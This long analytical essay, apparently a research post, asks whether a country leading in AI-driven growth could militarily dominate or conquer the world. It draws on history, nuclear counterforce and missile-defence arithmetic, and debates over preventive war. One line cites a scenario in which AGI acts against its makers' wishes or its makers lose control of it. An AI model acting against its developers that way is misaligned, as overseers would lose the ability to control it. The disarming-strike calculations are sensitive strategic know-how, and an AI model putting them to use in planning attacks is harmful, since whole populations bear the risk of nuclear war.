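People often cite the Gulf War of 1991 to show what superior technology can do. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the coalition's ground offensive took only 100 hours. About 300 coalition soldiers died, while estimates of Iraqi deaths run into the tens of thousands. The political scientist Stephen Biddle attributes the result to the combination of the coalition's technology and Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and failed to arrange proper warning of attacks, and the coalition's equipment let it punish these mistakes severely. On his account, a more skilful army with the same older weapons would have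 done considerably better.

The coalition did not try to govern Iraq. When the United States and its allies invaded again in 2003, they took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. The United States had an even greater economic advantage over North Vietnam and the Taliban, but it withdrew from both wars, and its enemies then took over the countries it had been defending. An earlier study by Beckley found that economic development largely explains military effectiveness. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of that study (2010) reports that he treated Vietnam as the exception that proves the rule.

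Vietnam and Afghanistan show that a rich country can win most of its battles and still fail to control the population. They are weaker evidence about a country that can police with robots and is willing to stay. The United States limited the force it used and eventually decided the wars were not worth continuing. The experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could make wars politically easier to wage and surveillance pervasive, which would remove two of the main difficulties of occupation.

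### Britain's industrial rise

The Industrial Revolution is the closest historical precedent for one country's growth accelerating before everyone else's. Assadi says it raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, while Davidson says that share reached only 8%, in 1900. Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the comparison behind his 95% scenario.

Angus Maddison's estimates of historical output support Davidson's figures. They give the following shares of world output, in per cent:

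| Country | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| France | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Germany | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 |
| China | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 |

Britain alone did not come near 15% in any of these years. Britain and India together had nearly 16% in 1913, so Assadi's figure would make more sense if it included part of the empire. Britain had a much larger share of industry than of total output. A university lecture, *World Capitalism*, puts the British share of world industrial production at 32% in 1870.

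Davidson's figure of an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output since 1500 is about right, but much of that rise happened before the Industrial Revolution. The share more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, then roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. The later rise is a better guide to the effect of industrialisation. With that smaller increase, the United States would reach just over half of world output, instead of the 70% or more in Davidson's comparison.

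British growth was also slow by modern standards. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that income per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate that doubles income in about 145 years. Britain's experience is therefore evidence about a moderate and very gradual acceleration in growth.

Britain could still defeat much larger economies. Interpolating between Maddison's estimates for 1820 and 1870 gives China nearly four times Britain's output in 1840, during the First Opium War. Britain was nearly four times as rich per person, so Beckley's measure would put the two countries about level, but the war was far more one-sided than that. Britain sent about 20,000 soldiers and sailors, many of them Indian, with modern artillery and a few steamships that could tow warships up rivers. In 1842 they took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze,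 and cut the route that carried grain to Beijing. China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

Britain could defeat China without matching its total resources because it could choose where to fight. It needed to control only a few ports and waterways to force China to sign a treaty. Britain did not conquer China, which would have meant governing more than 300 million people.

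In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman calculates that Europeans had conquered 84% of the globe by 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), he says that only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had really escaped, though a few smaller states, such as Siam and Ethiopia, had too.

Hoffman argues that European conquest grew out of centuries of war among European states, which led them to keep improving their gunpowder weapons. He doesn't think the Industrial Revolution explains it, because Europeans already controlled about 35% of the world's land by 1800, before industrialisation had made much difference to their armies. Industry made the later conquests easier. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick, who showed how steamships and quinine extended the reach of European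 armies.

The 84% belonged to several countries that competed with one another. Even the largest empire, the British, covered only about a quarter of the world's land. Britain never conquered its industrial rivals, probably in part because its lead in total output was small. By Maddison's estimates, the British economy was about the same size as the French one in 1820. In 1870 it was 1.4 times the size of either France's or Germany's, and barely larger than that of the United States. Britain had the world's strongest navy, but occupying a rival such as Germany would have required a large army, and Britain's was small by continental standards.

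The technological lead did not last either. Other countries copied British industry despite Britain's attempts to keep its machinery at home. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry was already 50% more productive per worker than British industry in 1870, and by the eve of the First World War, American manufacturing workers were twice as productive as British ones and Britain's share of world industrial production had fallen to 14%.

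Britain had a large technological advantage over countries that had not industrialised, and conquered or coerced many of them. It had only a modest advantage over countries that were industrialising a few decades later, and did not try to conquer them. If growth singularities followed the same pattern, the first few countries to have one might become too strong for each other to conquer, while other countries fell far behind.

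### A thirty-year lead

Kokotajlo argues that Britain or another great power could have gone much further if its lead had been longer. In his thought experiment, all of Germany in 1939 travels back to 1910 and fights the rest of the world, and he thinks Germany would probably win. He says that if planes built thirty years apart fought each other, the newer ones would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry.

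Kokotajlo quantifies the comparison with the Elo system used to rate chess players, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He rates Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He rates the Axis in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world, which implies about a 15% chance of winning. He says that these ratings are guesses and that he is no historian.

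A reader objected that Germany would soon run out of supplies, because it had no large reserves of fuel or munitions and the oil wells and steelworks of 1910 could not have supplied a 1939 army. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, and could then reorganise production within a year or two. The reader doubted that it would get that far, because Europe in 1910 did not produce enough of what the army needed. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

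The supply problem comes partly from the time travel. A country that gained a thirty-year lead in its own time would still have its trading partners and the industries that made its weapons. But it might lose access to foreign materials once it attacked, and its new weapons might depend on minerals or parts it could not produce at home. Such shortages would matter much more in a long war than in a short one.

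The reader's other example was the American invasion of Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s or earlier, so the technological gap was close to the one in the thought experiment. The United States removed the Taliban government within about two months but could not keep it out of power. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

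The thought experiment also leaves out the step of turning technology into weapons. Germany in 1939 already had planes and tanks, and crews who knew how to use them. A country whose laboratories were thirty years ahead but whose army still used ordinary equipment would be in a much weaker position.

### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a much shorter lead might be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the argument from his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. If AI rapidly improves itself, he writes, it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far better than humans. He expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones and robot factories to follow, and thinks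 older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

Aschenbrenner also cites the Gulf War as a precedent, attributing the coalition's victory to a lead of twenty or thirty years in technology such as guided weapons, stealth aircraft and night sights. A three-month lead would equal thirty years of ordinary progress only if military technology advanced 120 times faster than usual. At ten times the usual speed, which is the rate in the submarine example and about what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for technology as a whole, three months would equal two and a half years. Few wars have been decided by a gap that small. At that speed, the leader would need to be three years ahead to have a thirty-year advantage.

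Military superiority depends on how quickly weapons reach the armed forces. AI research might advance 120 times faster than it does now while aircraft production speeds up only fivefold. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore most plausible if software alone can do much of the damage, or if robots can build new weapons almost as fast as AI can design them.

*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, is more sceptical about the step from AI to power. Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

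- It could raise growth and productive capacity.
- It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world see.
- It could create new military capabilities.
- The AI could act against its makers' wishes, or they could lose control of it on a large scale.
- It could have political effects, for example by weakening social cohesion.

The last two could weaken the country that built AGI first. The others depend on whether AGI can do particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and Stokes warns that the conversion into power could sometimes be unworkable. For example, a navy gains little from an excellent submarine design if no shipyard can build it.

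Other security researchers are also cautious. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but is uncertain exactly what they would be. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* says that strategic surprise depends on integrating AGI into military capabilities. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examines how AI could affect competitions such as quantity against quality and hiding against finding. It concludes that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit fully.

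These warnings are strongest for the first months or years after AGI, when the armed forces would still depend on people and existing factories. They are less persuasive about a leading country whose economy has already grown a hundredfold with automated labour. By then the country would have solved many of the practical problems of using AI, and could afford to waste most of its military spending.

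### Cheap drones

The war in Ukraine suggests that new technology can also narrow the gap between rich and poor armies. Ukraine's economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's. Its small drones, many costing a few hundred dollars, have destroyed tanks worth millions. Ukraine has almost no warships, but its drone boats and missiles forced Russia to move much of its Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. In June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries inside Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10.

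Weapons like these make it more expensive to attack and occupy a country. They have been less useful for taking territory, and they did not let Ukraine drive out the Russian army. Russia also uses cheap drones in enormous numbers, so part of the benefit goes to the stronger side.

Ukraine's success may not carry over to a war against a country in a growth singularity. Cheap drones help a weaker army when each one destroys something much more expensive. An attacker with automated factories could send cheap machines of its own, and the outcome would depend more on how many each side could make. Ukrainian drones have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. A country defending itself against the main supplier of these parts would have to stockpile them or learn to make its own.

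## Whether the leader could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons

In a long conventional war, the side with the larger economy can usually replace its losses until the other side collapses. Nuclear weapons change this because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A rival could therefore destroy the leader's largest cities even if the leader's overwhelming conventional forces won every battle.

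### Why a small arsenal can deter a rich country

The political scientist James Fearon argues in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that nuclear weapons can protect a country from much larger rivals. North Korea has 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it dangerous for either country to invade. Similarly, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet have little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about.

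Assadi imagines a less extreme case, in which a coalition with 5% of world output faces one with the other 95%. He thinks the smaller coalition might still have considerable leverage if it had nuclear weapons. It would be far better placed than North Korea is today.

North Korea's survival shows that a poor nuclear power can be safe from much richer enemies, but not how much of that safety comes from its nuclear weapons. Nobody invaded it in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. By then it already had an alliance with China and the artillery near Seoul.

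Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a weak country better when its survival is at stake than in a dispute over a remote island. World conquest threatens the survival of every other government, so it is the kind of aggression that nuclear weapons are best suited to deter.

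*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when an attempt to disarm a nuclear rival would be worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

A government deciding whether to attack a nuclear rival would weigh the value of victory and the chance of success against the cost of the attack and the damage from retaliation if it fails. If the cost of the attack itself is small enough to ignore, a government that values victory at a hundredth of what it would lose in retaliation needs about a 99% chance of success to justify attacking. It needs about 91% if it values victory at a tenth of that loss, and 50% if it values the two equally. Deterrence therefore depends on how much the attacker values victory as well as on the defender's weapons.

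### What disarming a nuclear power would take

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, describes three ways to take it away. The attacker could destroy all the weapons, disable the command systems that transmit the order to fire them, or intercept the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods.

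To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, the leader would first have to find them. Silos stay in one place, although their missiles might launch before the attacking warheads arrive. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges. Submarines are the hardest to find, because they patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean and are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic.

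Disabling the command systems might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter with the prime minister's orders, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. These arrangements also make retaliation more credible. A government that had lost most of its weapons might prefer to surrender, since firing the rest would invite another attack, but an attacker could not count on surrender if the orders were already in place.

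Even a very successful attack could leave a country able to kill millions of people in the attacker's large cities. If the country has 200 warheads and the attacker destroys or intercepts 95% of them, 10 still arrive. The attacker might reach 95% by destroying 160 warheads in a first strike and intercepting 30 of the remaining 40 with missile defence. To bring the average number that arrive below one, it would have to stop more than 99.5%.

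The risk also depends on how the country spreads its weapons. If each of the 200 warheads independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that none do is about one in 28,500. If the country instead keeps 100 warheads on each of two submarines, the attacker might have a 95% chance of sinking each submarine in time. The average number of surviving warheads is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that none survive, which makes an attack much more tempting. Countries that can afford it therefore use many launchers of different kinds, so that no one breakthrough exposes them all.

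Experts disagree about how much a partial success is worth. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) suggests that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attack. Winter-Levy says that most academics hold a similar view, but that American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Damage limitation makes sense for a government that thinks nuclear war is about to happen anyway. It is a much weaker reason for a prosperous country to start a nuclear war, because that country could keep all its cities by not attacking.

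### The case that a large lead would be enough

Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology has for decades been making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017, better guidance had raised the chance to about 90%. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead's chance of failure was independent, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 accuracy and about two at the 2017 accuracy.

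Finding mobile weapons has become easier too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. During parts of the Cold War, the United States also trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to noisy Soviet submarines and the narrow waters they had to pass through. He adds that the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union completely.

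Lieber and Press think the most powerful countries can still deter attack by protecting their arsenals, but that weaker ones will struggle to protect theirs. This is worrying if only one country has a growth singularity, because every other nuclear power would become relatively weak.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error* (2019) that the article gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The evidence for growing vulnerability is much stronger for silos, whose positions an attacker already knows. Still, major powers have not behaved as if their deterrents were permanently safe. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books on the subject, says all four try to explain the puzzle of why these powers still compete militarily.

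Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of months could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably let a country eliminate a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He says better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones would sabotage weapons on land, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

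He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted. That was an excellent result against conventional explosives, but at the same rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through, and they could destroy three cities. Many of the Iranian weapons were slow drones, which are much easier to shoot down than intercontinental missiles.

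### Dominance below the nuclear level

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries and project power widely, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. This dominance might come from a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, or from far better drones than anyone else's. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could impose its will on everyone because it could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, for example by making their submarines easy to find or building a reliable missile shield.

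Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison fits a strategic monopoly better than subnuclear dominance, because the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities.

World conquest would require a strategic monopoly as long as any rival had a working nuclear arsenal and was willing to use it. But subnuclear dominance might be enough to conquer much of the world. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and more than half of the world's people live in countries without them. Some of those countries have nuclear-armed allies, but an ally might not risk its own cities to save them. If the United States were the leader, many of them would be relying for protection on the country that threatened them.

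The boundary between the two levels is blurry. A cyberattack that cut off a nuclear power's electricity and food would threaten its survival and might provoke a nuclear response. The leader would have to limit its demands, or advance in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a nuclear war. Winter-Levy accepts that AI may create new ways to pressure nuclear powers, but says that attempts to coerce them with sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have so far had very mixed results.

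### Countermeasures, testing and certainty

Fearon doubts that AGI, or even superintelligence, would give anyone a strategic monopoly. He complains that the debate becomes pointless if people can imagine AI doing anything physics allows, so he looks for narrower limits. For example, if a general chooses between two attack routes by privately flipping a coin, even a superintelligent AI cannot know the route until the general sends the order. An AI would also struggle to predict the outcome of an operation with thousands of interacting parts, because it would lack much of the necessary information.

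The defender has many countermeasures, some of them cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention covering roads with netting, building decoy launchers and playing recordings of submarines underwater, none of which requires AI as good as the leader's. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines became easy to detect at sea, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia. The defender could also get around a missile shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances, and Fearon thinks a desperate country might smuggle weapons into the leader's territory in advance.

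AI might help the side hiding weapons as much as the side searching for them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. Geist also argues that combining data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning no realistic computer could do it. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. An attacker might not need an exact solution, since good approximations exist for many intractable problems, but an approximation is of limited use if missing one submarine means disaster.

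The most persuasive objection is that the attacker couldn't test the whole attack in advance. It could practise many of the parts, but sinking a real submarine or shutting down a real command network as a test would alert the enemy. Its simulations would be only as good as its knowledge of some of the world's best-kept secrets. If success depended on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the whole attack would work only 37% of the time. At 99.99% reliability per step, it would work 90% of the time. Backup systems would improve the odds, but the attacker could not be sure that it had estimated those odds correctly.

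Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president today would have good reason to doubt it. A future president might be less sceptical after years of relying on AI that had almost always been right, including about things no human could check beforehand. That trust would make an attack more likely, whether or not the AI was right this time.

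### How a larger gap changes the answer

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that a disarming attack has been too expensive, not physically impossible. If AI made satellites, underwater drones and interceptors much cheaper for the leader alone, a lagging country might be unable to build countermeasures fast enough. Even the sceptics partly accept this. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new advantages faster than its rivals can adapt, and Lalwani says a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. Fearon's argument allows for powerful AI but assumes that the defender has the time and resources to respond.

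Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar of the other side's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. In his example, AI reduces the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, which makes defence ten times cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction in the cost of military hardware that he thinks possible by the mid-2030s would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

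A country with a large enough economic lead could defend itself against a rival's missiles even if interceptors remained much more expensive than missiles. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, and the leader spends the same share of its output on interceptors as the rival spends on missiles, a leader with nine times the rival's output can buy 0.9 interceptors per missile. With a hundred times the rival's output, it can buy ten.

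Firing ten interceptors at each warhead might be enough to stop a rival's attack under favourable conditions. In the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If their failures were independent, firing four at each of 200 warheads would let about eight through, and firing ten at each would stop all 200 about 93% of the time. In practice, a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the other nine. The rival could also put several warheads on each missile, or spend a larger share of its output on weapons.

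The length of the lead also matters. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming attack once its lead in AI was large enough. In the earlier examples, a six-month head start gave the leader a ninefold economic advantage for only seven or eight months. On these figures, the follower would catch up long before the leader was ready. But if AI made the preparations ten times faster, they would take two and a half to six months, which is less time than the advantage would last.

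The defender's equipment might also become obsolete before it could be replaced, as in the OpenAI paper's example of the Columbia-class submarines. Although a country cannot build a new submarine fleet in six months, it can send more of its existing submarines to sea, disperse its mobile launchers and put out decoys.

How much warning the defender gets depends on what the leader is building. Winter-Levy notes that other countries would notice if the leader filled the ocean with sensors or built thousands of interceptors. They might not notice if AI became much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals that the leader already collects. Early in a growth singularity, a lead in software could therefore give the leader a hidden advantage in finding weapons, before it had the factories to mass-produce interceptors for those it missed.

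A country trying to conquer the world would also have to overcome more than one arsenal. If one of the nine nuclear powers had an independent 95% chance of disarming each of the other eight, its chance of disarming all of them would be about 66%. It might start with the weakest, but that would warn the rest. Pimpale points out that alliances might force it to fight several of them at once anyway.

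A leader that was a few times richer than Russia or China for less than a year would almost certainly have to accept that either could destroy some of its cities. If it was a hundred times richer for several years, it might well be able to disarm a country with a small arsenal. Nobody knows whether it could disarm a country with a large, dispersed arsenal, because that depends on technologies that do not exist yet.

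### Whether missile defence would help everyone

Assadi expects that if every country had reliable missile defence, those with the strongest conventional forces would benefit most. This would probably help the leader in a growth singularity. North Korea, for example, could no longer make up for its poverty by threatening a few cities with nuclear missiles. Sharing perfect missile defence with the whole world might then make conquest easier, unless countries could deliver the bombs another way.

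Imperfect missile defence could have the opposite effect, because protecting cities is much harder than protecting an arsenal. The leader would have to stop nearly every warhead aimed at its cities, whereas its rival would need to save only a few missiles. Suppose the leader fires one perfectly accurate warhead at each of 200 silos, and the rival's interceptors stop 10% of them. The rival still has 20 missiles, and if the leader's interceptors also stop 10%, 18 of those get through.

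Cheap interceptors would therefore strengthen deterrence if both countries acquired them while they were still mediocre. But the follower would be in danger if the leader's defences became nearly perfect long before its own improved. This could happen if physical technologies are as hard to copy as modern fighter planes have been, even if AI software keeps spreading within months.

Defending a whole country against missiles is now extremely expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. That is about $175 billion a year, well under 1% of American output. An economy a hundred times larger could easily afford a far more ambitious system, but it would take time to build, and rivals would probably notice it being built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn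 in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to use their nuclear weapons in a crisis.

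## Whether a country able to conquer the world would do so

The closest precedent for a country with an overwhelming lead is the United States from 1945 to 1949. It alone had atomic bombs, and its factories were undamaged while most other industrial countries were in ruins. It did not try to conquer the world, but doing so would probably have required greater sacrifices than its people would have accepted, so it is hard to tell how much of its restraint was a choice.

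### The American nuclear monopoly

George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, wrote in the February 1948 *Report by the Policy Planning Staff* that the United States had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3% of its population. One half is too high if read as a share of output. American factories made about 45% of the world's industrial goods that year, but Maddison's estimates put the American share of total output at about 27% in 1950, nearly three times the Soviet share. The Allies had a similar lead over the Axis in 1944 and still faced another year of hard fighting.

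The United States also had few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives totals of 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A study that General Lauris Norstad (1945) circulated in the Army Air Forces estimated that the country needed between 123 and 466 bombs to be ready to attack any other power or combination of powers. The stockpile passed the lower figure only around the time the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, in August 1949. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the military stored the 50 bombs of 1948 in pieces, a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

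In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a May 1949 report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assessed the likely effects of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet urban areas over about a month. Assuming that every bomb reached its target, they estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender. They thought that most of the population would become more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East until it began to run out of fuel. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost about 27 million people. The United States would have had to invade to conquer the country.

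The United States also did little to make itself able to conquer other countries, so its inability was partly a result of its unwillingness. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have taken over the most dangerous atomic facilities everywhere and America would eventually have given up its bombs. It restored Japan's sovereignty within ten years of occupying it, and together with Britain and France did the same for western Germany.

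American officials did consider starting a war. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper from April 1950, conceded that atomic weapons could deal the Soviet Union a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war. It still rejected an unprovoked attack, partly because the attack would not force a surrender and partly because most Americans would find it unacceptable. A few months later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

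Moral objections to a war are easier to uphold when it would be long, bloody and uncertain. The American case is good evidence that a democracy with a threefold economic lead and a few dozen atomic bombs may decline to fight such a war, but much weaker evidence about a government that could win in a week without losing a city. It is also a single case, and nobody knows what Hitler or Stalin would have done with a nuclear monopoly.

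### Russell's case for threatening war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. The Spectator (1947) reported his view that no resolution outlawing atomic weapons would survive the outbreak of a war, and that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could stop countries from building them. He thought delay would be disastrous. In a speech in Amsterdam reported by the news agency NZPA, he predicted that if war came after Russia had a store of bombs, Russian troops would occupy western Europe, America would bomb it, and Russia would bomb Britain.

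Russell's remedy was for all countries that favoured international control of atomic energy to form an alliance and threaten Russia with war unless it joined and allowed inspections. He described the plan in a letter of May 1948, quoted in the Russell Archives' catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*. He did not expect the Russians to give in without a fight, and wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

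Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of it. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, replies that he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Russell's own statements varied. In a letter of September 1945, recorded in a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he called preventive war the only way to save the world but said he would never advocate it. Blitz's distinction between a conditional threat and advocacy of war is valid, but it matters less for the 1948 letter, in which Russell expected the threat to fail and wanted to carry it out anyway.

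A simple inequality shows what Russell's argument depends on. If deaths are all that matter, an early war is worth fighting only when:

X < p × q × Y

X is the number of people the early war would kill, Y is the number a later nuclear war would kill, p is the chance that the later war will otherwise happen, and q is the chance that the early war will prevent it. Suppose X is 10 million and Y is 400 million. If the early war were certain to prevent the later one, it would be justified on these terms whenever p was above 2.5%. If it had only a one in ten chance of preventing the later war, p would have to be above 25%.

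Harmon and colleagues' estimates suggest that q was low in the 1940s. Russell may also have overestimated p, since there has been no nuclear war so far. But a long peace does not prove that the risk was small, and Rendall and colleagues consider it almost certain that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail. A leader in a growth singularity might face a much lower X and a much higher q than the United States did in 1948, which would make Russell's argument more tempting.

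### Whether conquest pays

*Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), by the political scientist Peter Liberman, examines what occupiers have gained from industrial societies. Its cases include German rule in western Europe, the Japanese empire in Asia and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Liberman found that a sufficiently ruthless occupier could extract a great deal. Germany took roughly a third or more of French national income in most years of the occupation. Industrial economies produce far more than their people need to survive, and the railways, records and police forces that keep them running also help an occupier control them. Most people keep going to work because they have families to feed and little chance of driving the occupier out.

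This is compatible with Harrison's finding that incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered. If a country's income falls by a third and the occupier takes a third of what remains, the occupier still gets 22% of its prewar income.

Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquering the most advanced economies has become less profitable. Multinational companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader would capture only some of the stages. For example, an invader that took Taiwan's chip factories intact would still need Dutch machines and the engineers who service them. Advanced economies also depend on skilled people, who can leave or do their jobs badly, and on foreign investors, who would stay away. Dispersed production would be less of a problem for a country conquering the whole world, because it would eventually control every stage. Unwilling experts would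 remain a problem for as long as the country needed them.

The blogger Ben Hoffman gives a more general version of the argument in *Paths to singleton*. He argues that two things stop the strong from taking everything from the weak. Fighting uses a lot of resources, and the most valuable thing the weak have is often their own capacity to produce, much of which is destroyed by enslaving them. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles. A sufficiently superior attacker could win using few resources, then put copies of its own software to work on whatever it captured.

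Machines would also make an occupied country easier to police. By the RAND analyst James Quinlivan's rule of thumb, countering a serious insurgency takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States would need about 160 million to occupy the rest of the world at that ratio, and it has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. If each were a robot costing $15,000, Erdil and Besiroglu's rough figure for hardware that can do one worker's job, the total would be $2.4 trillion, or about 8% of a year's American output. Police robots might well cost ten times as much, but an economy a hundred times larger could buy them with less than 1% of its annual output. The robots would come late in the acceleration because robot production is starting from a low level.

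Yet the same machines would make the spoils of conquest, such as factories and workers, less important to the leader. If the leader produced 90% of world output and took a third of everything the others produced, its income would rise by only 3.7%. If its economy doubled every year, it would grow that much in about 19 days without conquest.

Growth cannot create more land or minerals. The United States has about 6% of the world's land. If solar power on land set the growth ceiling, conquering the rest would raise that ceiling about sixteenfold. The economic motive for conquest could therefore be weak during the acceleration and become strong near its end, unless resources in space were easier to reach by then. The people living on the land would have little protection, since the conqueror would not need their work or cooperation.

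The victims could also try to make themselves less worth conquering. Hoffman points out that they might set up their hardware or software to become useless if captured. This would deter an attacker that wanted their computers, but not one that wanted their territory or feared their weapons.

### What the leader could do instead

An overwhelmingly strong country could get much of what it wanted without governing anyone else, by continuing to outgrow the others. Forethought suggests that the leading country might persuade the others not to resist by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty. They would have to believe that it would keep this commitment even after they could no longer punish a breach.

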